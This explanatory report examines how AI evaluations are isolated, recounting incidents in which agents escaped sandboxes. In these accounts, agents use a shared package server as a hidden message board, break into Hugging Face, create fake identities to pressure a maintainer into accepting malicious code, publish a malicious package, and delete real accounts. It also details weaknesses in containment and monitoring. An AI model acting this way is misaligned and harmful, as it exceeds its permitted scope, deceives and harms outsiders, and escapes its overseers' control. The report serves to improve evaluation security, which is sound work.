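A credential, such as a password or an access key, lets an agent use a service with the permissions of the credential's owner. An agent that finds a powerful credential may not need to break through any other layer, so the safest place for credentials is outside the sandbox. Deno Sandbox, a commercial product that Willison describes, gives the code a placeholder instead of the key. When the code sends a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key. The agent can use the service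 but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The method works only for services whose requests the proxy can read and rewrite, and it depends on the proxy being secure.

The agent can still misuse any access the key gives it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which part of the booking service it could use, but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular user, action, resource and condition.

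Testers could also ask a person to approve each use of a credential. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the trade-off that Microsoft faced with an agent for its cloud service. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous. Permanent credentials gave it more autonomy but made it less safe. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. A test with 100,000 steps would need a great many reviewers for each of them to stay attentive.

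Giving each run its own credential, valid only for the services it needs, limits the damage without requiring a reviewer. However, someone has to build a system to issue and cancel these credentials. Sharing one credential among many runs is easier, and OpenAI did this in the environment where its July 2026 incident began.

### How a package server became the way out

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the original layout. Each run had its own container, with network limits that OpenAI set separately. Many tasks required agents to install software packages, so OpenAI used a product called Artifactory to run an internal server that fetched packages from public sites on the containers' behalf. This reduced direct contact with the outside and made downloads more reliable.

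The network rules blocked direct connections from the sandbox to the internet but allowed connections to the package server, which could itself connect to the internet. Many runs used the same server with the same credential, and that credential also allowed agents to store files there.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file |
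| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 4–6 July | The server fails under heavy agent traffic, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 10–13 July | Agents use exposed credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
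| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the incident public |

Agents in separate containers came to use a shared package server as a message board. The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these environments, but the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to communicate, because the server connected their containers.

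In July, OpenAI addressed the flaw it had found by removing the shared credential from new runs, blocking the vulnerable functions and restricting the requests agents could make. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents used a different flaw in it to reach the internet. The server still connected the sandboxes to the internet, so any new flaw in it could reopen the route.

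On 9 July an agent took control of the VM that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound limits blocked the attempt, but they covered only direct connections, and the agent then reached the internet through the package server.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were looking for material related to a cybersecurity test that may have included unsolvable tasks. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under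 13 hours.

The agents also found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Other people had left them there, so keeping OpenAI's own keys out of the sandbox would not have prevented this. Testers can't know which credentials an agent will find once it has internet access.

The package server also kept material between runs. On 19 July, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access. They then took control of a connected cluster and created new entry points from the internet, which may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal environment. Fresh containers provided some of the separation between tests that Babcock and colleagues had asked for, but the containers all shared the same package server.

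### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked all outbound access from its research sandboxes, then removed Artifactory from the research environment. Its longer-term redesign requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in VM-based sandboxes, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the cluster's infrastructure. Supporting services that the code can still reach must be isolated, restricted or replaced so that they don't become a less protected route out.

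High-risk runs are not allowed any internet access, direct or indirect. If a task needs web pages, the run can use only a service that supplies stored copies. Other research projects may fetch live pages through this service only if OpenAI approves each case. New controls are meant to stop a run, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI plans to attack these defences regularly with its own models, and it has added monitoring after missing early alerts.

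The change to supporting services seems the most important, because agents had already gained control of a VM and still needed the package server to get out. Even a hardened server remains a possible way out if it connects to both the sandbox and the internet. Testers could remove this connection by loading a fixed set of packages before the run and giving each sandbox its own copy. But then an agent couldn't install a package that nobody thought to include, and AISI points out that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need. Similarly, a stored copy of the web may lack the page that a human attacker would have looked up.

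### Independent layers and shared flaws

OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls for each security goal. The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Suppose that each of three layers fails to stop an escape once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 500 chance of a common flaw that bypasses all three layers. The chance of an escape becomes

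1/500 + (499/500 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.002001,

or about 1 in 500. The common flaw has made an escape about 2,000 times more likely.

| Number of layers | Chance of escape if all failures are independent | Chance with a 1 in 500 common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 83 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 476 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 500 |

Because the layers may all share a flaw, adding a third reduces the risk only slightly, and adding a fourth hardly reduces it at all. Testers would reduce the risk much more by looking for the shared flaw. If they reduced the chance of that flaw to 1 in 50,000, the total risk with three layers would be about 1 in 48,000.

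Several layers of isolation can fail together if they share a flaw. A package server that connects the sandbox to the internet can bypass the container, the VM and the network limits at once. If two firewalls take their rules from the same settings file, a single mistake opens both. An administrator credential that controls every layer creates the same risk. OpenAI's two network layers will therefore provide much less protection than two independent layers would if the same people, software or credentials can change both.

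If each run carries an independent risk of one in a million, 1,000 runs carry a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. This calculation doesn't apply to a design flaw, because the flaw is present in every run, and agents that can leave messages for each other have to find it only once.

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real rates. They also assume that failures are accidental, but an agent may look for the weakest point and try again when blocked. A layer that fails in one of 100 random trials could fail much more often against an agent with several hours to study it.

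### The debate over whether sandboxing is enough

Cerrudo (2026), in *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS*, reported that OpenAI paused tool-using work with its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent used DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, to get around its internet restrictions. Security specialists disagree about whether failures like these come from a limit of sandboxing itself or just from badly built sandboxes.

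In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, worries about what agents can do without breaking out of their sandboxes. He compares the danger to a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. A worm made of text would need instructions that take over an agent, and an agent that passes them on. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He then imagines the same thing happening among people's personal assistants through email, Slack and shared documents. Green also mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although nobody has yet seen such an attack outside research.

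Stronger VMs wouldn't stop a worm that spreads through agents' messages, because each agent would have permission to read the message it received and to send the next one. Blocking the messages would stop it, but people use assistants partly to handle their messages.

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, blames OpenAI's sandbox. He thinks a freely available model from 2025, given software built for the purpose, could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way, and that the incident surprised only people who expected OpenAI's sandboxes to be better. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, also calls OpenAI's sandboxing lax, but accepts that the company may yet explain its choices. If they are right, the incidents are weak evidence of how well a carefully built sandbox would hold.

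OpenAI's account partly supports them. It describes a shared server that agents could write to, with a shared credential and an internet connection, all weaknesses that security engineers already knew about. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the server in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws, both at OpenAI and at Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have tested Ptacek's claim about a 2025 model. The Trail of Bits result suggests that an ordinary VM fails to contain a strong current model.

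There is even less evidence about much more capable systems. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that Yudkowsky's role-plays helped persuade early AI safety researchers that confining a superintelligence was a dead end. It also describes a newer report by the think tank RAND, which argues that practical safeguards could be reliable even against a superintelligent agent. RAND presents this as a hypothesis that nobody can yet test on such a system.

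How well isolation can confine current agents depends largely on what the test requires them to access. An agent can solve a capture-the-flag exercise with preloaded packages, no network and no shared storage, which removes the route that Green describes. Most of the remaining risk comes from flaws in the VM or the harness, and good engineering can reduce it. A test of how an assistant handles real email can't remove that route unless testers simulate the email. If they keep the live connection, even a flawless VM won't protect the people who receive the agent's messages.

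## Choosing how much access to give the system

In a July 2026 test by AISI, agents acted against strangers without escaping their sandboxes. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's other systems. They did not need to, because the testers had deliberately connected them to the live internet.

### The AISI test of July 2026

To compare an established cyber range with a new one, AISI ran seven models on the two between 25 and 28 July, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. According to OpenAI's own account of the test (2026), each agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack and several systems it was not, but gave no rules for using the internet.

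In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went out of scope on the live internet. AISI counted 19 separate actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of scope | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press one of them for approval. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful. On GitHub, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access token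 that another developer's agent had left in public view. It also opened accounts with outside services and tried and failed to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet.

On 28 July, three days after the test began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

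People outside the test stopped the worst of it through their own vigilance, since the sandbox protected only AISI's own systems. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and the fake accounts failed to change that decision. The website Hyrax credits the refusal to a 24-year-old student. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

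### Why the internet was on

AISI allowed internet access because the agents needed to download tools and the testers wanted conditions close to those of a capable human attacker. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute's technical report, which calls the access a "deliberate part" of the testing. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

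An agent needs much less access to download tools than to imitate an attacker. Downloads would only require a one-way transfer of files into the sandbox. The serious actions in July all involved sending something out, such as code, messages or account registrations. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope actions were not necessary for the task. An agent limited to downloads could still have attempted the challenge, and it would have had far fewer ways to involve people outside the test.

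Open access only partly explains what happened. Some prompts had errors that made the task look impossible within its limits, and most runs stayed in scope despite having the same connection. But without the connection, no agent could have contacted the maintainer.

### How often to expect an out-of-scope run

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of about 8%. If runs are independent and a new batch has the same mix of models, the chance that at least one run in a batch of 20 goes out of scope is

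1 − (112/122)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82,

or about 82%. A tester who repeats this setup 20 times should therefore expect an incident.

The chance that a batch of 20 runs includes at least one out-of-scope run depends heavily on which models are used. At Mythos 5's rate of 9 out-of-scope runs in 43, the chance is about 99%. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is about 44%, though that figure rests on a single out-of-scope run. The other five models had no out-of-scope runs in 44, but at the 95% confidence level that result is still compatible with a rate as high as 6.6%, which would give a batch of 20 a 74% chance.

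The runs were also not independent, since agents reused what earlier agents had left on GitHub. The 82% estimate is therefore too high for a fresh batch. If five of the ten out-of-scope runs happened only because of material left by others, the rate for an agent starting with nothing would be 5 in 122, and the chance of at least one out-of-scope run in a batch of 20 would drop to 57%. The same dependence makes a bad batch worse, because one agent going out of scope can lead others to do the same.

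These numbers come from one difficult challenge with unusually permissive settings, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents would do this elsewhere. AISI has since replayed the scenario to study what the models understood about it. But the numbers do show that a rate that looks low for a single run can be unacceptable for a whole evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times.

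### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had finished a first phase of security work and could resume most of its evaluations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

Under the new policy, testers must justify internet access each time. Previously, the cyber ranges, where agents practise attacking networks, had it by default. AISI has also tightened network controls, added real-time monitoring of runs, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. It had already been using fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where a mistake was most likely to hurt someone.

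AISI still wants to keep its ranges realistic, so it needs something to replace the parts of the internet that agents can no longer access.

### Substitutes for the live internet

Testers can replace the internet in several ways, described here in order of how much the agent can see of the outside world, starting with the least. The risk doesn't rise in quite the same order, because some imitations show the agent a great deal without connecting it to anything.

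**Preinstalled tools.** Testers install the software they expect an agent to need before the run. The tools are real, so the agent uses them exactly as it would elsewhere, but it can't fetch anything the testers forgot. Because the machine has no outside connection, the remaining risk lies in flaws in the sandbox itself.

A **package mirror** is a local copy of a public collection of software packages. The agent can choose from thousands of packages and has to work out which ones it needs, as a human attacker would. The mirror will lack any tool released after it was copied, which matters when a test depends on a recently discovered flaw.

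The main risk with a package mirror is that it may really be a proxy that fetches packages from the internet on request, like the server through which OpenAI's agents got out. A true mirror has no connection to the internet while the test runs. If agents also can't write to it, they can't use it to leave each other messages.

**Stored copies of web pages.** An agent can read and search saved documentation, forum posts and notices of software flaws. Text copies well, but pages that require a login or change in response to the reader do not. A bigger limitation is that the agent can't read pages that nobody thought to save.

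Stored pages would have given the same information to all seven models that AISI was comparing on two ranges. On the live web, someone may publish a solution between one run and the next. Testers can also remove known solutions from a stored collection. The collection may still include pages with working credentials or text written to mislead agents, but either does much less harm when the agent has no connection through which to act on it.

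OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes "building an offline world" for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that those models will no longer have internet access during training. The decision suggests that OpenAI considers an offline world good enough for most of what its models need to practise. It is weaker evidence that offline tests can predict what a model could do with the real internet.

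**Imitation services.** Testers can run their own version of an email system, a code-hosting site or a company network. Cyber ranges are the most developed example. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, but these were too simple and unrealistic, and they represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI's custom ranges include several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

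The malicious code in July could have gone to an imitation code-hosting site, with another model playing the maintainer, so that no real project was involved. This test would show whether an agent attempts the deception, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the deception works, since a model may be easier or harder to fool than a human maintainer.

Simulated systems are dangerous when the test environment is connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI describes a test by Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for AI developers, in which a fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The environment was supposed to have no internet access, but it did, and the model broke into the real site.

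**Tools simulated by another model.** Instead of running the agent's commands, testers can have a second language model write what the computer might have returned. The agent can then appear to have access to the whole internet, including banks and power stations, while it only exchanges text with the second model.

Anthropic used simulation to study behavior that would be too risky to test on a live network. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating, then put it in simulated scenarios that drew on the AISI and OpenAI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

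The method is much worse for measuring ability, because the simulating model determines whether an attack succeeds. It may let an attack work that would fail on a real machine, or leave out a file that it made up an hour earlier. If it gives a believable response 99.5% of the time, the chance of a 500-step run without a mistake is about 8%. A mistake can also reveal to the agent that its surroundings are fake. The comparatively mild behaviour of the public models is therefore weak evidence that they would behave the same way on a real network.

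**Approved lists of live sites.** An agent can reach real, current pages, but only on sites that testers have approved. This avoids stale copies, but the agent can again affect real servers and people, so it matters exactly what the list allows.

A list of approved addresses is too crude a control. GitHub is an obvious site to approve because it offers many security tools, but it is also where the July agents submitted malicious code and left messages for each other. A list that allowed GitHub would have permitted the most serious sequence in the AISI test, or most of it. Testers need to approve particular actions, such as downloading from a named project without logging in.

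An agent can send information out even when it downloads a page, because it has to request an address. At six bits per character, a 100-character address can carry 600 bits, more than the fifty multiple-choice answers that already seemed hard to check. Testers can reduce how much an agent sends this way by allowing only addresses they have listed in full, but then they could usually have saved the pages in advance.

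### Working credentials

Access to a website often matters less than having an account on it. With an account, an agent can post, send messages and change other people's data if its permissions allow. Many tests need only credentials that work inside the cyber range, such as a password for a simulated employee. These are as realistic to the agent as any other password, but they don't work outside the range.

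For tests that need real credentials, ASD advises organisations to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. A key that lasts 30 days may remain useful for up to 720 hours after an agent leaks it, compared with at most five hours for a key that expires at the end of a five-hour run. An agent in the next run can't reuse the expired key either. Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment.

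Testers can set an expiry date only on the credentials they issue, so short-lived credentials don't restrict accounts that agents open for themselves, as agents did in July. Withholding credentials is therefore a weak limit on the open internet unless network rules also stop agents from opening new accounts.

### One task in four settings

Suppose a simulated company runs an outdated web application on one server and keeps its payroll file on another. The agent starts outside the company's network and has to read the file. A human attacker would probably look up known flaws in the application, find or adapt a tool, take over the first server and look there for a way into the second.

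| Setting | What the agent can reach | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | The range and preinstalled tools | Whether the agent can carry out the attack using what it already knows | Its ability to find missing tools and information | Nobody outside, unless the sandbox fails |
| Mirrored | Also a package mirror and stored web pages | Whether it can research the flaw and choose suitable tools | Its use of information newer than the copies | Nobody outside, unless the sandbox or a supporting service fails |
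| Approved list | Also live documentation and notices of flaws, for download only | Whether it can use information published that day | Its use of outside accounts and servers | Owners of the approved sites, and others if the limits fail |
| Open | The whole internet | Which outside resources it chooses, and whether it stays in scope | How real employees of the target would respond | Anyone online |

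The sealed test is easy to interpret if the agent succeeds. An agent that can read the payroll file without looking anything up could almost certainly do it with internet access. If the agent fails, the testers don't know whether it lacked the skill or just one piece of software. The mirrored setting helps to separate these explanations. If the agent now finds the right tool and reads the file, it probably failed before because it lacked the software.

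The approved list adds least for this task, because the application is old and the stored pages already describe its flaws. The list would matter more if the company ran current software with a flaw announced that morning. The test would then be harder to repeat, because an agent tested a week later might find a complete guide to the attack.

Opening the whole internet to the agent adds less realism to a simulated attack than it first appears to, because it makes the attacker's resources more realistic but not the target. The simulated company has no employees online. If the agent tries to trick someone into revealing a password, anyone it contacts on the live internet will be a stranger with no connection to the payroll file. To test whether the agent can deceive an employee, testers have to create an imitation employee, which they can do in a sealed range.

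Testing a system with access to the outside world provides strong evidence about its conduct. AISI learned that agents would deceive real people to get a flag, which a sealed test could not have shown in the same way. But the experiment involved people who had never agreed to take part.

For ability tests, it makes sense to start with a sealed environment and add access only when a failure leaves real doubt about the agent's ability. If an agent solves 60 of 100 such tasks in the sealed setting and another 25 with mirrors, only 15 might justify live access. At AISI's overall rate, running all 100 on the open internet would produce about eight out-of-scope runs, while running 15 would produce about one, with a 72% chance of at least one. That chance might well be higher, because the remaining tasks would be the hardest, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push agents towards transgressive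 solutions.

Going through several settings also takes time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for its evaluations. A team with three days may not have time to build a good imitation of the internet and run the same tasks in it twice. Developers could give testers more time, or testers could build reusable environments before the next model arrives. Giving the agent access to the real internet is quicker than either, which may be part of the appeal.

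### The debate over live access

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that certain models should be given controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he says testers are obliged to find out what models can do, and must get them "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Irregular accepts that controlled access may let models exceed their boundaries, but considers it critical for some evaluations.

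A serious argument supports this position. If a sealed test makes a dangerous model look weak, its developer may release it with inadequate safeguards. Criminals would then discover its real ability by using it on the live internet, where it would affect many more people than a test would have. But Irregular has a commercial interest in running realistic tests, and its misconfigurations had let models reach the internet. These facts don't make Lahav wrong, but they are reasons to ask what "controlled" would mean in practice.

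Other specialists want a true air gap, with the test run on dedicated machines that have no physical connection to the internet or other systems. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, argues that air gaps are no longer really optional because agents will look for flaws that let them jump from one layer to the next. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl agrees that developers should consider them.

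OpenAI's later experience supports Sidhu's worry. When the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. A connection that testers think they control may give an agent more access than they intended. An air gap removes all network routes and would also have kept the agents in the AISI test from reaching anyone outside.

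An air gap would also be hard for outside testers to adopt. Most of them connect over a network to a model running on the developer's computers. To let them test it behind an air gap, the developer would have to give them a copy of the model, one of its most valuable assets, and the testers would need the hardware to run it and the security to protect it. They could instead work at the developer's site, but they would lose some independence. An air gap seems most practical for a developer's own riskiest tests, or for a government institute with secure facilities.

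Anthropic's rule falls between these positions. By default, cyber evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation. The rule covers every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic follows it internally. When a test may need the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go outside their declared scope.

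Much depends on the word "reliably". If runs go out of scope at AISI's rate of 10 in 122, and a monitor halts 99% of those in time, there is a 56% chance that at least one gets through over 1,000 runs. To bring that chance below 5%, the monitor could miss no more than about one out-of-scope run in 1,600. It would also have to stop the action before it took effect, because some effects can't be undone, such as a stranger reading a message. Better models and clearer instructions may reduce the rate of out-of-scope runs, which would allow the monitor to miss a larger share of them. At July's rate, few if any tests could meet the condition with full internet access.

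The Scottish security executive Federico Charosky is more resigned. He thinks that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that this can't be reversed, according to Insurance Journal. That may describe current practice, but earlier accidents are a poor reason to permit more. No internet access seems to me the right default to the extent that testers can copy what a task needs into the test environment, and for most cyber tasks they can copy a great deal.

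### Who should approve an exception

The person running a test is badly placed to decide whether it needs internet access, because they have a deadline, want a good result and bear little of the risk. ASD addresses its guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI models, such as chief information security officers. It recommends that organisations first work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. A leader who must approve that analysis can compare the value of internet access with harms that the test team might overlook.

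When an outside body tests an unreleased model, the developer should also have to agree to the model's level of access, because the developer knows how the model has behaved elsewhere and the testers know their own environment. Anthropic already makes this a joint decision. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lower safeguards, agrees on scope, and handles credentials.

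Neither the developer nor the tester can consent on behalf of anyone else. AISI contacted GitHub after the incident, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. Before giving an agent access to a live service where it could post, open accounts or change data, testers could ask the owner's permission, as security firms do before they attack a client's network. Many owners would refuse, which would give the testers a good reason to build an imitation of the service.

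A useful request for an exception would name the sites and actions that the agent needs, explain why a stored copy or an imitation won't do, and set a date when the access ends. It should also apply to only one model, because safe runs with one model are weak evidence about its successor, as AISI found when it applied an old judgment about internet access to Mythos 5. Earlier advice from ASD (2026) to give agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature is sensible for a system that stays the same.

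## Checking the task and stating its limits before a run

Deciding to keep a test offline only helps if the machines are actually disconnected. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several outside organisations during tests that Anthropic had meant to keep off the internet. Irregular had built the test environments, and a configuration error had left them online. Testers could have caught this error, and several others behind the year's incidents, with quick checks that would barely have reduced the tests' useful results.

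### An open connection that nobody noticed

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The search had missed some transcripts, and in September Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, a single run from January. It also reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

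All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, and in each one Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access.

| Model | What went wrong or misled the model | What the model did outside the exercise | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took over an outside machine and read one person's personal information | 1 |
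| Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a software package that nobody had published | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them | 1 |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | 1 |

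Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two, and Irregular now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each challenge with its customers.

The fault also stayed hidden because models rarely made harmful use of it. They did so in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular found that the attacks usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. At the time, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 95% chance would have required sampling about 39% of the transcripts. Even a reviewer who opened one of the six transcripts would have seen an agent attacking a computer, which is what agents are supposed to do in these exercises. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed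 to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

The connection was open whether or not a model used it, so testers could have found it before the run by trying to load an outside web page from every machine the agent could reach. The internal research model got to the internet through its target machines, so a check from the agent's own machine alone might have missed the connection.

Checks need to be repeated because their results can go out of date. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. A fictional company's name can also come to match a real one as new websites appear. Irregular had searched for real companies with the same name as its fictional one but missed a little-known website, and it now wants to recheck names before each run. Testers could avoid the problem by using web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which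 internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, but an agent would easily recognise such a target as fake.

The same fault affected OpenAI and Meta, whose models each attacked a real website from an Irregular environment. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation during a capture-the-flag test, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* (Shepparton News) reports that Irregular called this the "exact same" problem with its environment.

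Irregular traces all these disclosures to a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes four challenges, which suggests that the open connection was present in more than one. Three developers had relied on one company's settings, and any of them might have found the fault by testing the connection itself.

### Asking the model to attack its own sandbox

Trying to load a web page can show that a connection is closed, but an agent might still be able to open it. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to let the model examine the sandbox first. The model reads the configuration and looks for weaknesses. The testers then ask it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

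It makes sense to use the model under test, because a weaker model or a human reviewer may miss a flaw that this model would find. Testers then have to repeat the exercise for every new model, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

A few practice attempts are not enough. Suppose a serious escape attempt succeeds once in 200 tries. Ten practice attempts would reveal the weakness only about 5% of the time, while 600 would reveal it 95% of the time. If the evaluation has 3,000 runs and one in 100 turns into a serious attempt, the chance of a real escape is about 14%. Anthropic recommends doing this testing at length before an evaluation for much the same reason. That may be difficult in the two or three days Irregular typically has for its evaluations, though a connection check fits easily.

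A failed escape attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since the model might not have tried its hardest. And no escape exercise would have revealed that a fictional company shared its name with a real one.

The simple checks probably deserve priority. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden resources. It did find various configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

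### Tasks that nobody has solved

Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that a challenge can be solved in principle. If the target is offline or the task has no solution, an agent will often look for another way to finish, which may take it outside the exercise.

In OpenAI's July incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, despite many attempts. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

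If the agents discussed *D* tasks in all, then 0.93*D* of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07*D* from the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93*D* / 198) ÷ (0.07*D* / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to appear on the board as a task that some model had solved. Since 93% is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

This doesn't prove that impossibility itself caused the trouble. Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard, though ExploitGym's developers had said that a fraction of its tasks might be impossible. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. But testers can benefit from removing the tasks without separating these causes.

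Testers would also have lost very little by removing them. A model that solves 350 tasks scores 39% on the full set and 50% on the remaining 700. Every model scores zero on the other 198, so dropping them doesn't change how the models rank. Testers would lose the chance to see a new model solve one of these tasks for the first time. A good compromise would be to keep the tasks that have a known solution and run that solution through the harness beforehand to confirm it still works. Testers could save the doubtful tasks for a separate test with tighter isolation and a shorter time limit.

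Impossible tasks had already caused trouble in training weeks earlier, so screening only ExploitGym would not have been enough. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but its attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file wrote the first note on the message board.

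### Mismatched prompts and broken targets

A solvable task can become impossible if the agent gets the wrong instructions. In AISI's July test, the testers sometimes gave agents on the harder of two ranges the instructions for the easier one, according to a summary in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A harness could prevent this by refusing to start unless the prompt matches the range.

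AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. But it doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain why the agent overstepped, because in some runs it did so even though it had the instructions it needed.

A task can also break during a run. The internal research model's target was set to shut down after 24 hours, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The harness should therefore check during the run that the target still responds, and end the run if it doesn't.

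Agents also need a way to quit. When the early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target, it recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to quit seven more times, and during the same run it broke into an outside system. Testing the quit command once before the run would have revealed the error.

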